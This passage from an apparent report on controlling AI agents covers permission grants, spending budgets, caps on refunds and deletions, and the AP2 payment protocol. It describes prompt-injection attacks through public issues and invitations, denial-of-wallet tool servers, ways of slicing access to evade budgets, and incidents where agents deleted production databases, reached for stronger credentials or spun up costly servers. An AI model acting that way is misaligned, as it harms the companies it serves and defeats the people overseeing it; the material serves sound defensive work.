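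In the worked example, an agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. To fix a failed build, it reads the code for six minutes and then holds write access for another six, which uses 93 units in total. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. Later, the agent reads an instruction, hidden in a public issue, to collect private code and publish it. It gets access to eight of the user's 48 private repositories before it has too little budget left for another. When it tries to publish the code, the system blocks it because publishing would combine all three properties.

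The ban on combining the properties provides most of the protection here. Budget use depends on how long access is held, and copying a repository can take seconds. Under the example's formulas, an attacker who requested one repository a minute and released each after ten seconds could read all 48, because even the last would use only about 4 units, less than the budget regains in a minute. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, and recommend a ban or separate approval for anything irreversible.

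The ban also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading a public issue, unless the owner approves an exception. The proposal includes only a short simulation, with no measured rates of attack success, task completion or false refusal.

One part of the idea does have a test. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran ToolPrivBench on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The tools were simulated, there was no attacker, and nothing prevented the agent from ignoring the labels. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked. The model Qwen3.5-397B gave these results:

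| Information given to the model | Used a risky tool before trying all the standard ones | Used a risky tool at any point | Completed the task without a risky tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to prefer low privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the risky choice; the model tried each standard tool once and then used a risky one. The instruction helped more, partly because it told the model to retry at the same level of privilege. Labels giving the tool's response time, an irrelevant fact, did not reduce risky choices in any of the eight models.

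Temporary errors caused most of these choices in the two smaller Qwen models. Qwen3-8B used a risky tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, and used one too early in 56.6% with them. The agent at PocketOS also began looking for a stronger credential after something failed. A harness that automatically retries temporary errors might therefore prevent some escalation with less work than a new permission system would take.

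The models were not the newest available, and the better ones made fewer mistakes. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a risky tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it stopped after the errors and reported them. For a company, an unfinished task is much better than a direct write to the HR database. Even with both aids, Qwen3.5-397B used a risky tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so labels cannot replace an enforced limit.

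### Damage outside the laboratory

The experiments on PAuth, AgenTRIM, risk-aware gating and tool labels all used simulated tools, and none included an attacker who studied the defence and adapted to it. Records of real failures are much messier, but they help check which permissions matter.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which Halamish and Tokarev (2026) published for the security company Cyera, is the largest such collection among the sources here. They gathered 7,246 public records from incident databases, the security press and online forums, covering September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

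These totals should be read with caution. The three published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, or 218 in all, and the report does not explain how that figure relates to either total. It says the 188 cases involved corporate production systems, but its examples include a wiped Windows drive and a transfer between one person's cryptocurrency wallets. Several examples rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. The PocketOS entry says some recent data was permanently lost, but Railway had recovered it a month before Cyera published the report.

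Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting Agent Guardian, a product the company launched that summer. Cyera's collection shows a sharp rise in cases from December 2025, but companies were also using many more agents by then. Without knowing how many agents ran safely, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these records.

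Of the 137 cases in the largest category, 65 involved deletion and destruction of code, 30 service disruption, 23 hidden corruption of data and 19 financial loss. Deletions probably attract more reports than less noticeable errors. Still, few everyday tasks require permanent deletion, so a company can usually leave that permission out of a grant without blocking much work.

### When the service's permissions are too coarse

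An outside service may not offer a grant as narrow as the company wants. GitHub's older personal access tokens, for example, have a "repo" permission that covers every repository the user can reach. Parkinson and colleagues calculate that an agent using such a token through GitHub's MCP server gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent with this kind of access to read private repositories and publish their contents.

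GitHub also offers newer tokens that an owner can restrict to reading one repository, which would have prevented this attack. Where a service has no equivalent, the company can hide most of the tools from the agent and have a gateway refuse any other requests the agent shouldn't make. This works only for requests that pass through the gateway, and a compromised tool server that holds the token can still do everything the token permits.

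Sharma and colleagues argue that services cannot solve the problem by offering more permissions. A service could offer "transfer up to $500", but it would need a separate permission for every useful combination of amount and recipient. It could not offer "a quarter of my balance", because the amount is unknown when the user grants the permission. For services that do not adopt PAuth, the researchers suggest a trusted proxy that holds the broad token and checks each call, though the protection then depends on how reliable the proxy is.

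That argument holds for payments to changing recipients, but ordinary limits are more useful than it implies. A token that can read only one repository is not precise enough for every task, but it would have prevented the Invariant Labs attack. A company can also narrow a coarse permission by changing the account behind it. If the agent has its own GitHub account with access to only one of the company's repositories, even a "repo" token cannot reach the others. Before connecting an agent to a service, the company should check what the service's narrowest credential permits, because rules on the agent's side cannot limit what the service allows someone to do with a stolen token.

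### Separating test from production

An agent needs freedom to experiment when it is writing or repairing software. A company can allow this in a test environment and keep the production grant narrow, as long as nothing the agent can reach in the test environment gives it access to production. That requires separate accounts, credentials and networks, and backups that no agent in either environment can delete.

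Production services should reject test credentials, whatever the agent believes about its environment. Telling the agent that it is working in a test environment does not keep it out of production. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it used a token that also worked in production. A database name such as "customers-test" does not restrict access either, and it may be out of date or wrong.

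Separation does not help when an agent has a legitimate job in production. Halamish and Tokarev cite press reports that an AI coding agent at AWS, while troubleshooting, decided to delete and recreate part of a production environment. The outage lasted about 13 hours and affected a cost-analysis system. An agent with that job needs to inspect production and perhaps restart programs. A company can decide separately whether the agent may delete the environment, and could allow it in testing but not in production.

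A company can also use a test environment to help choose the production grant, by giving the agent broad permissions there, recording which ones it uses and removing the rest. But the agent may use permissions it doesn't need. If it changed an employee's listed manager by writing to the test database, copying its recorded permissions would give it write access to the production database. Somebody has to ask whether a narrower tool would have worked, then rerun the tasks with only that tool.

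The second run also lets the company measure false refusals for itself. Suppose 200 typical tasks all succeed with broad permissions, and 188 succeed with the proposed grant. The company can examine the 12 failures and add only the permissions those tasks needed. It should also test rare jobs, such as closing the accounts at year-end, because a grant based on an ordinary month will block them when they are most urgent and people are most tempted to switch the limits off.

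## Rate limits and budgets for the cost of running an agent

A narrow grant limits what an agent may do, but usually not how many times, and each repetition costs money. The company pays a provider for every model call, and often pays other services for searches, data or rented computers. Besides rate limits, the company can set a budget, which caps a running total such as the dollars spent on a task. These limits cover the cost of running the agent, while money the agent pays to others needs its own controls.

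### How costs run away

Providers charge by the token, which in this context is a piece of text about the length of a short word and has nothing to do with credentials. Each model call normally includes the whole history of the task, and the provider charges for all of it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the initial input has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls use this many input tokens:

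N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Suppose P is 2,000, T is 1,000 and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens:

| Calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.20 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $3.98 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $15.45 |

Making ten times as many calls costs 79 times as much. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, text the provider cached from an earlier call costs a fraction of the normal price. Caching lowers the cost in each row, but the cost still grows much faster than the number of calls.

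A loop is therefore much more expensive in an agent than in an ordinary program. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. A loop in the feature that shortens long histories cost one Claude Code user $235 in four days. The largest loss in the collection, reported by a user of another project, was about $2,150.

Khan added feature requests and gaps that developers had acknowledged, for a total of 110 entries. Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 entries. Another 13 involved growing context, and 11 involved an agent handing work to several sub-agents. Two people who independently sorted the entries agreed only moderately on the causes. Khan also chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the collection shows that overspending recurs but not how often.

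An agent can also run up charges beyond the cost of the model. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked to join on May 9 to index the network. The agent mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it decided the scan required five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates of everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server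 could have done the job.

A cap on model spending would not have prevented this bill, because the money went to servers. The key's expiry date did not help either, because the agent ran up the bill within a day.

### Tools that waste money on purpose

Some people on DN42 joined in. Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's AWS traffic and on trying "LLM tarpits" against it. Security researchers call an attack meant to run up the target's bill "denial of wallet".

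Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious MCP servers that return the correct result only after a series of numbered calls. In each call, the model has to write out a long, useless list. They tested this on six models in a simulated agent. The largest increase in a model's average output was 658-fold, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, and the smallest was about 66-fold. A user might not notice, because the agent still completes the task. With Llama 3.3 70B on one benchmark, the attack inflated the cost and the model still answered correctly in 96.2% of queries, compared with 98.1% correct answers without the attack.

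Zhang and colleagues' attack used padded tool results that encouraged the agent to fetch more. Their most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for their most expensive normal session. They report that one session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call, but these sessions began with prompts of only 2 to 10 tokens, so the dollar figures are a better guide.

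Skills can carry the same attack. In *SkillBloat* (2026), a malicious skill raised the cost of a very simple coding task from $0.21 to $5.41. This was one of the worst cases, and the most effective attacks used about 5 to 10 times the normal number of tokens on average. At $5.41 per run, a company that ran the task 10,000 times a day would pay $54,100 a day instead of $2,100.

### Token buckets and fixed windows

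Anthropic's API and many other services limit requests with a method called a token bucket. (These tokens are permits, unrelated to either text or credentials.) The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits per second until it is full. Each request uses one, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. In t seconds, the service can admit at most this many requests:

b + rt

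The bucket starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt over t seconds, where r is the refill rate per second, so an agent can make at most b + rt requests in that time. With 20 permits and a refill rate of one per second, an agent can make 20 requests at once and up to 80 in the first minute.

A fixed window is simpler than a rolling one. The service counts requests, refuses any beyond the limit, and starts again from zero each minute. If the limit is 60, an agent can make 60 requests in the last second before noon and 60 in the first second after it, which is twice the limit in two seconds. A rolling window prevents this by counting requests over the previous 60 seconds, but the service has to store the time of each request. Monthly budgets are usually fixed windows, so an agent with a $1,000 budget could spend $2,000 around midnight at the end of a month.

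A cap on requests does not cap cost, because some requests cost far more than others. In the earlier example, the first call costs $0.006 and the hundredth costs about $0.30. Khan tested three popular agent frameworks that limit the number of steps, on a task that kept retrying. Spending reached as much as 1,395% of a cost cap of about half a cent.

Providers also limit model tokens per minute. These limits are closer to cost but don't match it, so a company that wants to limit its spending has to track it in dollars. For example, Anthropic's standard input limits don't count tokens read from the cache. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can process ten million if 80% of them are read from the cache, and pays for all ten million, though at a lower price for the cached ones.

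### Reserving money before each call

An agent that makes several calls at once can exceed its budget if the system checks the balance before each call and adds the cost afterwards. This method works reasonably well when the agent makes one call at a time. But suppose the cap is $100, the agent has spent $99, and it starts 40 calls at once that cost $0.50 each. If every call checks the balance before any other has recorded its cost, each finds $1 left and proceeds, and spending reaches $119.

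Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents sharing a cap of $0.0006. Each made a $0.00023 call, and together they exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault happens but not how often it causes trouble in practice.

The software can prevent the fault by reserving money before it makes the call:

1. It works out the most that the call could cost.
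2. It checks that spent + reserved + maximum is no more than the cap. If so, it adds the maximum to the reserved total, and otherwise it refuses the call. No other call can change the totals during this step.
3. It makes the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost, it removes the reservation and adds the actual cost to the amount spent.

With $99 spent, the software admits two of the 40 calls and refuses the rest or makes them wait. If those two turn out to cost $0.20 each, the remaining $0.60 is enough to admit one more. Spending cannot exceed $100, because the amount spent plus the amount reserved never exceeds the cap and no call costs more than its reservation.

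When Khan added a lock and reservations to the same test, spending stayed under the cap in all 30 trials. Only one of the three sub-agents could run, though the cap would have covered the actual cost of two, because the software reserved $0.00031 for each call and two reservations would have exceeded the $0.0006 cap.

### What a reservation requires

Before each call, the software must calculate the most the call could cost. It can do this by setting a limit on the output and adding the price of the input to the price of the longest output allowed. Khan's default method estimated the input length from the size of the request and reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting the tokens with a tokenizer reduced the reservation to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

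Reserving more money than tasks need leaves part of the budget unused. In a test with 40 tasks, Khan's software spent $0.0404 of a $0.05 cap, completing 22 tasks and refusing the other 18.

Khan excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for this text, and Khan found that the usual output limit did not cap it. A company that uses such models should set the provider's limit on reasoning and compare the amounts it reserves with its bills.

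Some software reserves an estimate of each request's cost instead of the maximum. Hadrian, a gateway for model APIs, sets aside $0.10 per request by default. In the $100 example, it would admit ten of the $0.50 calls, and spending would reach $104. That is much closer to the cap than $119, but still over it.

A rented server costs money until somebody turns it off, so its total cost has no upper limit when the agent starts it. To reserve budget for it, the company has to set a maximum lifetime and have software outside the agent shut the server down when that time is up. A $2-an-hour server with a three-hour lifetime then needs a reservation of $6.

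All calls also have to use one shared counter. If two copies of a gateway each keep their own total, each will allow spending up to the full cap. An agent that finds another key can bypass the counter, just as it can bypass a credential broker.

Finally, the software needs a rule for calls with an uncertain outcome, such as when the connection drops and the provider may or may not have done the work. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only after confirming that the call never started. Otherwise, it charges the maximum to the budget unless it has a better measurement. A retry needs its own reservation, because the provider may charge for both attempts.

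### Budgets for calls, tasks, agents and teams

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, part of its Agentic AI Lens guidance, recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. A company can add others, and a call has to fit within all of them:

| Budget | Example cap | Problem it limits |
|---|---|---|
| One call | $0.50 | A huge document in the model's input |
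| One task | $10 | A loop |
| One agent, per hour | $20 | Many tasks failing overnight |
| One team, per month | $2,000 | Steady overuse |
| Whole company, per month | $20,000 | Too many new agents |

The hourly cap limits the speed of spending, so a fault that begins at 6 p.m. costs at most $280 by 8 a.m., when somebody can look into it. Without the cap, a faulty agent could use the team's $2,000 in one night.

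Sub-agents should draw on the budget of the agent that started them. If each agent instead gets its own $10, and one agent starts 20 sub-agents that each start 20 more, the company has authorised 421 agents to spend a total of $4,210 on a task budgeted at $10. *Agent libOS* prevents this by charging each sub-agent's costs both to that sub-agent and to every agent above it.

Khan's software instead divides the parent's budget among the sub-agents, which is simple but can leave each one with too little. When Khan divided the $0.0006 three ways, each sub-agent got $0.0002 but had to reserve $0.00031, so none could run, whereas one could with a common pool. Khan wrote the software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after dividing it. This prevents a programmer's mistake from breaking the cap. For a single agent, though, a four-line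 counter in Python kept spending within the cap just as well.

### What providers offer

Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes budgets in a gateway that sits between a company's programs and its model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic set limits on their own APIs, the former described in OpenAI's *Spend limits*. Anthropic also has a gateway that companies run themselves, covered in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announced monthly caps for projects. AWS Budgets covers cloud spending in general:

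| Control | What happens at the limit | How late it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare gateway | Blocks requests or switches to a cheaper model | After each request finishes |
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification only | No figure given |
| OpenAI hard limit | Blocks requests | "Not instantaneous", with no figure |
| Anthropic API spend limit | Blocks requests | No figure given |
| Anthropic apps gateway | Blocks requests | After each response |
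| Google Gemini API cap | Blocks requests | About 10 minutes |
| AWS Budgets, according to InfoQ | Sends alerts or triggers actions | Up to 24 hours |

None of these providers documents reserving each call's maximum cost in advance, so a company should expect to go somewhat over any of the limits. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below what they can afford, because they have to pay for any excess.

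The amount spent beyond a cap is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the control's delay. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that lost $14,000 in a day, or about $9.70 a minute on average, after attackers stole its AWS keys and used them to run Claude models. At that rate, a control with a ten-minute delay would have allowed about $97 of spending beyond the cap, while one that counted spending a day late could have missed the entire $14,000.

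For cloud services, watching for the action is faster than watching for its cost. AWS's activity log records a new server within minutes. InfoQ also recommends rules that stop an agent's account from creating expensive types of server, which would have blocked the five large ones on DN42. An agent could still start a thousand small servers, so the company should limit their number too.

The Agentic AI Lens recommends enforcing budgets with Cedar rules at AWS's gateway, but it doesn't provide a ready-made control. Keeping a running total there requires a history-based rule or another trusted counter. The gateway handles an agent's tool calls, so the company also has to count the agent's model calls.

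Cloudflare can give each agent a separate budget based on an "agent_id" label attached to its requests. If the agent's environment supplies the label, a compromised agent can make up a new label and get a new budget, so a trusted proxy should add the label instead.

OpenAI has changed what happens when a project exceeds its budget. When it introduced project budgets, the settings page said that OpenAI would reject requests over the limit, as quoted by Willison in *OpenAI*. According to a later description, quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, requests would continue. OpenAI added the current hard limits on July 22, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, so a company that set a budget before then may still need to switch on enforcement.

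Anthropic lets customers set limits for separate workspaces, but a limit on the default workspace may not count or stop usage from Managed Agents sessions. The organisation-wide limit does cover those sessions. If the database for Anthropic's apps gateway does not respond within two seconds, the gateway allows the request by default, but a company can set it to refuse the request instead.

### When an agent reaches its limit

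A sudden stop can waste all the money the agent has spent. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and its budget runs out after 6,000. The company has two incomplete sets of records and may have to pay for the whole job again. The harness should save progress after each batch and stop only between batches. It should also hold back a small amount, such as $0.50 of a $10 budget, so the agent can record what it has finished and what remains.

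Limits that are too tight interrupt ordinary work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. In *SkillBloat*, limits on output reduced the costs caused by attacks but could also disrupt the task.

Zhang and colleagues also tried releasing money as the agent made progress. An agent started with $0.10, and its cap rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 when outside software confirmed that it had reached a milestone. It completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed $0.10 cap. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

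This comparison favours the new method, because its agents could spend up to 60% more. The test did not include a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have done just as well on these tasks. Releasing money in stages should be more useful when an agent is stuck or under attack, because an agent that reaches no milestones gets only the first $0.10. However, somebody has to define milestones that software can check without relying on the agent's own report of progress, and this is hard for a task such as "look into this complaint".

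AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget so that they can keep finishing tasks. This works better on a busy day than when an agent is stuck in a loop, because each call in a loop wastes the same amount at any speed. For a runaway session, AWS recommends a cutoff.

Switching to a cheaper model when the budget runs out keeps the agent working, but the cheaper model may be easier to mislead, as in Gray Swan's coding test. An attacker could use up the main model's budget and then send the prompt injection.

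The agent can also ask for more money. Anthropic has an API that lets companies list and approve requests for higher spend limits. The approver should be able to see how much the agent has spent and which of its results someone has checked, because an agent stuck in a loop may well report that it has nearly finished. The agent must not have a credential that lets it approve its own request.

The harness also has to detect when the budget has run out. Many services use the same error code, 429, for "too many requests this minute" and "no money left this month". Retrying later makes sense in the first case, but an agent that does the same with an empty budget could keep retrying for weeks. Anthropic's apps gateway marks budget refusals as not to be retried, and its API uses a separate error code for a monthly cap. The harness should pause the task when the budget runs out, as it should in a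 broker outage.

### When one agent uses up everyone's budget

A shared budget protects the company's money but lets one agent stop the others' work. Suppose ten customer service agents share $100 a day. If one gets stuck in a loop and spends it all by 9:10 a.m., the other nine can't work until the budget resets at midnight. An attacker can cause this with a padded tool result. A customer could do it by sending the agent thousands of long messages, so a public service also needs a limit for each customer, which should be hard to evade by opening new accounts.

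Individual caps prevent this if they add up to no more than the total. With $10 each, no agent can spend another's share, but a busy agent has to stop at $10 even if the others are idle. A compromise is to guarantee each agent $6 and let them all draw on the remaining $40, up to $10 each. A faulty agent can then spend at most $16 a day, and the other nine keep their guaranteed $54 and at least $30 of the shared money.

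Companies also need an overall spending cap in addition to individual caps. In Anthropic's apps gateway, a group's limit applies to each member separately, so a $500 monthly limit allows 200 developers to spend a total of $100,000 a month.

An organisation can use up its rate limit in the same way. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation that may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and restricts one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces can then always use at least 10,000 between them, however busy that one is.

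Reservations can also block people's work. An agent that starts 200 calls with a maximum cost of $0.50 each ties up $100 until they finish, even if each one ends up costing a cent. The cap on each agent's share should therefore count both reserved and spent money.

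## Caps and approvals for payments, deletions and other consequential actions

A cap on running costs does little to limit harm, because some of the most harmful actions are among the cheapest to run. The model call behind a deletion may cost a fraction of a cent. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the production database, and a $10 task budget would cover many such requests. To limit harm, a company has to count the effects of an agent's actions, such as dollars paid out, records changed and people contacted.

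### Limits on effects

The support agent's grant lets it refund up to $50 per request. It could issue 200 refunds of $50 in a day, costing the company $10,000, without exceeding that limit. A daily cap of $1,000 would stop the agent after 20 of these refunds.

Each kind of cap limits a different failure:

| Cap | Example | Failure it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | $50 per refund | One refund of $5,000 | Hundreds of $50 refunds |
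| Total per period | $1,000 a day | Hundreds of $50 refunds | The same loss again the next day |
| Number per period | 40 refunds a day | A loop that issues one-cent refunds | 40 wrong refunds |
| Recipients | 30 customers emailed a day | A wrong message to every customer | 30 wrong messages |
| Records per action | 10 records | One command that changes a whole table | The same command, repeated on other records |
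| Speed | 5 refunds an hour | A large loss before anyone can react | A slow, steady loss |

The $1,000 daily cap on refunds limits the loss to $1,000 a day, but if nobody notices for 30 days, the total could reach $30,000. The company therefore also needs an alarm, for example one that goes off when the agent reaches its cap two days in a row. An attacker who knows about the alarm could take $950 a day without setting it off, so someone should also compare refunds with returned goods.

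A rate limit gives people time to react. Suppose the agent can issue five refunds at once and five more each hour, and the company takes two hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. By then the agent can have issued at most 15 refunds, worth $750 at $50 each. Without the rate limit, it could reach the daily cap in seconds.

A single request can also change many records. If an agent tries to correct one customer's address but leaves out the part of the command that selects the customer, the database changes every address. A database tool can guard against this by making the change provisionally, counting the affected records and undoing the change if there are more than ten. This cap would not have helped PocketOS, whose whole database was on one volume, because deleting a volume counts as one change regardless of how many records it holds.

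The normal workload is a good guide to the size of a cap. If refunds usually total $600 a day and reached $850 on last year's busiest day, a $1,000 cap will rarely interrupt anyone. If a product recall requires $5,000 of refunds in a day, the agent should have to ask a person for more, because a cap high enough for a recall would be far too high for an ordinary day.

Caps on consequential actions need a shared counter and reservations, as running budgets do, and the counter should include scheduled actions. The documentation for Dakota, a payment API, describes caps on the amount and number of payments, both per payee and across all payees. Scheduled payments count towards the period in which they fall due. If an agent may pay out $1,000 a month and has scheduled $700 for the 28th, it has $300 left for that month. The documentation warns that a program that checks only the caps for individual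 payees could exceed the agent's overall limit.

### Permitted actions that add up

The daily refund cap is a simple aggregation bound. In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for controlling agents and found aggregation bounds the least satisfied. Eight families did not provide them at all, and the other two, information-flow control and signed records of an action's history, provided them only in part.

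Two of the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, and they acknowledge that a gap in their 89 sources does not prove that no solution exists. The finding also applies mainly to information. The researchers call for a limit on how much an agent can learn relative to what its task requires. Limiting this is much harder than limiting refunds, because a counter can add up dollars but not what an agent has learned.

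A daily cap on how many customers' records an agent can read slows bulk copying. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers and its database returns at most 20 records per request. An agent can still copy the whole database with 500 requests. A cap of 100 different customers a day would stretch this to 100 days without blocking an agent that handles 60 tickets a day.

Counting fails when several answers together reveal something that none reveals alone. Suppose an agent may see a group's total pay but not individual salaries. It asks for the total pay of a ten-person team and gets $1,200,000, then asks for the total for the nine members who joined before this year and gets $1,090,000. The newest member therefore earns $110,000. Database designers have defences against this, such as auditing queries and adding random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues point out that these defences do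 not carry over to an agent that combines calendars, emails and customer records in ordinary language.

Several agents can also exceed a sensible limit together while each stays within its own cap. Ten support agents with a daily cap of $1,000 each can refund $10,000 a day. A dishonest customer could get a refund from one agent, a voucher from another and a credit note from a third. The company therefore needs caps on the totals for each customer and for the whole company, as well as for each agent.

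Hartman describes a more serious version, in which an attacker takes over several agents and combines their access. One agent might read the payroll and pass it to another that is allowed to email outsiders. Each agent acts only once, so a counter doesn't detect the attack. Hartman proposes looking for suspicious patterns across agents, but includes this only in the most advanced version of the broker. A new deployment also has to run for a while before normal behavior can be established.

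To enforce aggregation bounds, a company has to keep a shared record that no agent can change. It should contain:

- running totals for each agent, customer and recipient, and for the whole company
- actions that are planned or in progress
- the sensitive or untrusted data that each agent has read, and what it has passed to other agents
- the task to which each action belongs

Researchers have tried several ways of using such a record. Query budgets limit the number of reads, but two reads were enough to reveal the salary. Information-flow control labels data, for example as "payroll", and blocks labelled text from leaving the company. Software usually can't tell which parts of the model's output depend on the payroll data, so it has to label everything the model writes after reading it, and the agent may soon be unable to send anything. Signed histories are more useful for investigating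 a leak than for preventing one.

Elastic least privilege uses a cruder rule that is easier to enforce. It never lets one session combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. Because the rule applies to each session separately, two agents that exchange data could get around it unless the labels marking data as untrusted or sensitive stay attached.

The company also has to decide where to make the check. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The email service receives a valid token and an outside address, just as it would if the user had asked for the message. The harness can record that the model has just read an untrusted invitation, but it cannot stop a call that reaches the email service by another route. The harness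 therefore needs to check the history, and the email service needs to refuse any request that has not passed that check.

### What a user signs in the Agent Payments Protocol

When an agent buys something, the buyer's limits have to work at other companies, such as the shop and the card issuer. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the protocol relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. A checkout mandate covering the goods goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate covering the money goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment.

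A user who is present approves the finished order. A user who will be away signs "open" mandates that contain limits, and the agent later adds "closed" mandates for a particular order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition sneakers. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into two open mandates. They allow it to buy one pair of these sneakers from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour.
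2. A "trusted surface" displays these limits to the user. This is a screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved. The user confirms, for example with a face scan, and the software signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief cannot use them without the agent's private key.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs a description of the order.
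4. The agent signs two closed mandates, each containing a fingerprint of the merchant's description.
5. The credential provider checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the order against the user's limits and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

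Ordinary software must make all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to the agent. The user can set these limits, among others:

| Limit | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and quantity | One pair of the sneakers | Merchant |
| Shop | One named shop | Merchant, and credential provider as the payee |
| Amount of one payment | $200 or less | Credential provider, and the card network if there is one |
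| Total of repeated payments | $1,000 | The same |
| Repetition | Monthly, at most 12 times | The same |
| Payment date | March 31 to April 30 | The same |

Hostile text on a shop's website cannot widen these limits once the user has signed them. It could still lead the agent to make a bad purchase within them, such as paying $200 for sneakers that another permitted shop sells for $120. The agent also drafts the mandates, so if it has already read hostile text, the user has to spot any wrong shop or amount on the screen before signing.

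The limits on totals and repetition work only if the credential provider keeps a record of earlier payments. AP2 requires it to add each approved amount to a running total. According to Farigate's documentation, its product for checking AP2 mandates records these two limits but does not yet enforce them. A company should therefore test them with a payment that would take the total over its limit.

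An agent could also use the same open mandates at two shops at once. AP2 forbids reusing them until the first attempt has failed, but this rule applies to the shopping agent, which AP2's designers elsewhere treat as a potential attacker. The credential provider should therefore keep its own list of used mandates.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on one payment in whole cents, but gives 100.50 as one example and shows the total limit as 1000.00. Software that reads 20,000 cents as dollars would allow 100 times the intended amount.

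### Disputes and the state of the standard

If the wrong shoes arrive, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the order's fingerprint and check that all the documents refer to it. If the merchant accepted an order for shoes other than the ones it sent, its own records are evidence against it. If the agent put the wrong shoes in the mandate and the user signed it, the same records support the merchant's case.

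AP2 does not specify how to decide a dispute, how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator obtains them. The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the user approves, as in the sneaker example. The signature then shows that this company vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is with that company.

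Vague instructions are also hard to turn into limits. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but AP2's standard limits can't express "close". The agent would have to list acceptable tickets, or the merchant could ask the user to return and confirm.

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would in future protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error, if a registered agent had sent it proof of what the customer wanted. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the protection may not cover subjective requests such as "best" or "really nice". In October, American Express published a framework for collecting this proof, but the framework had no live integrations at the time.

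The law is also unsettled. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports payments lawyer Judie Rinearson's view that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents, and new regulation will be necessary in the long term.

AP2 is still a pre-release. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is to develop it further. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2, released with the donation, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

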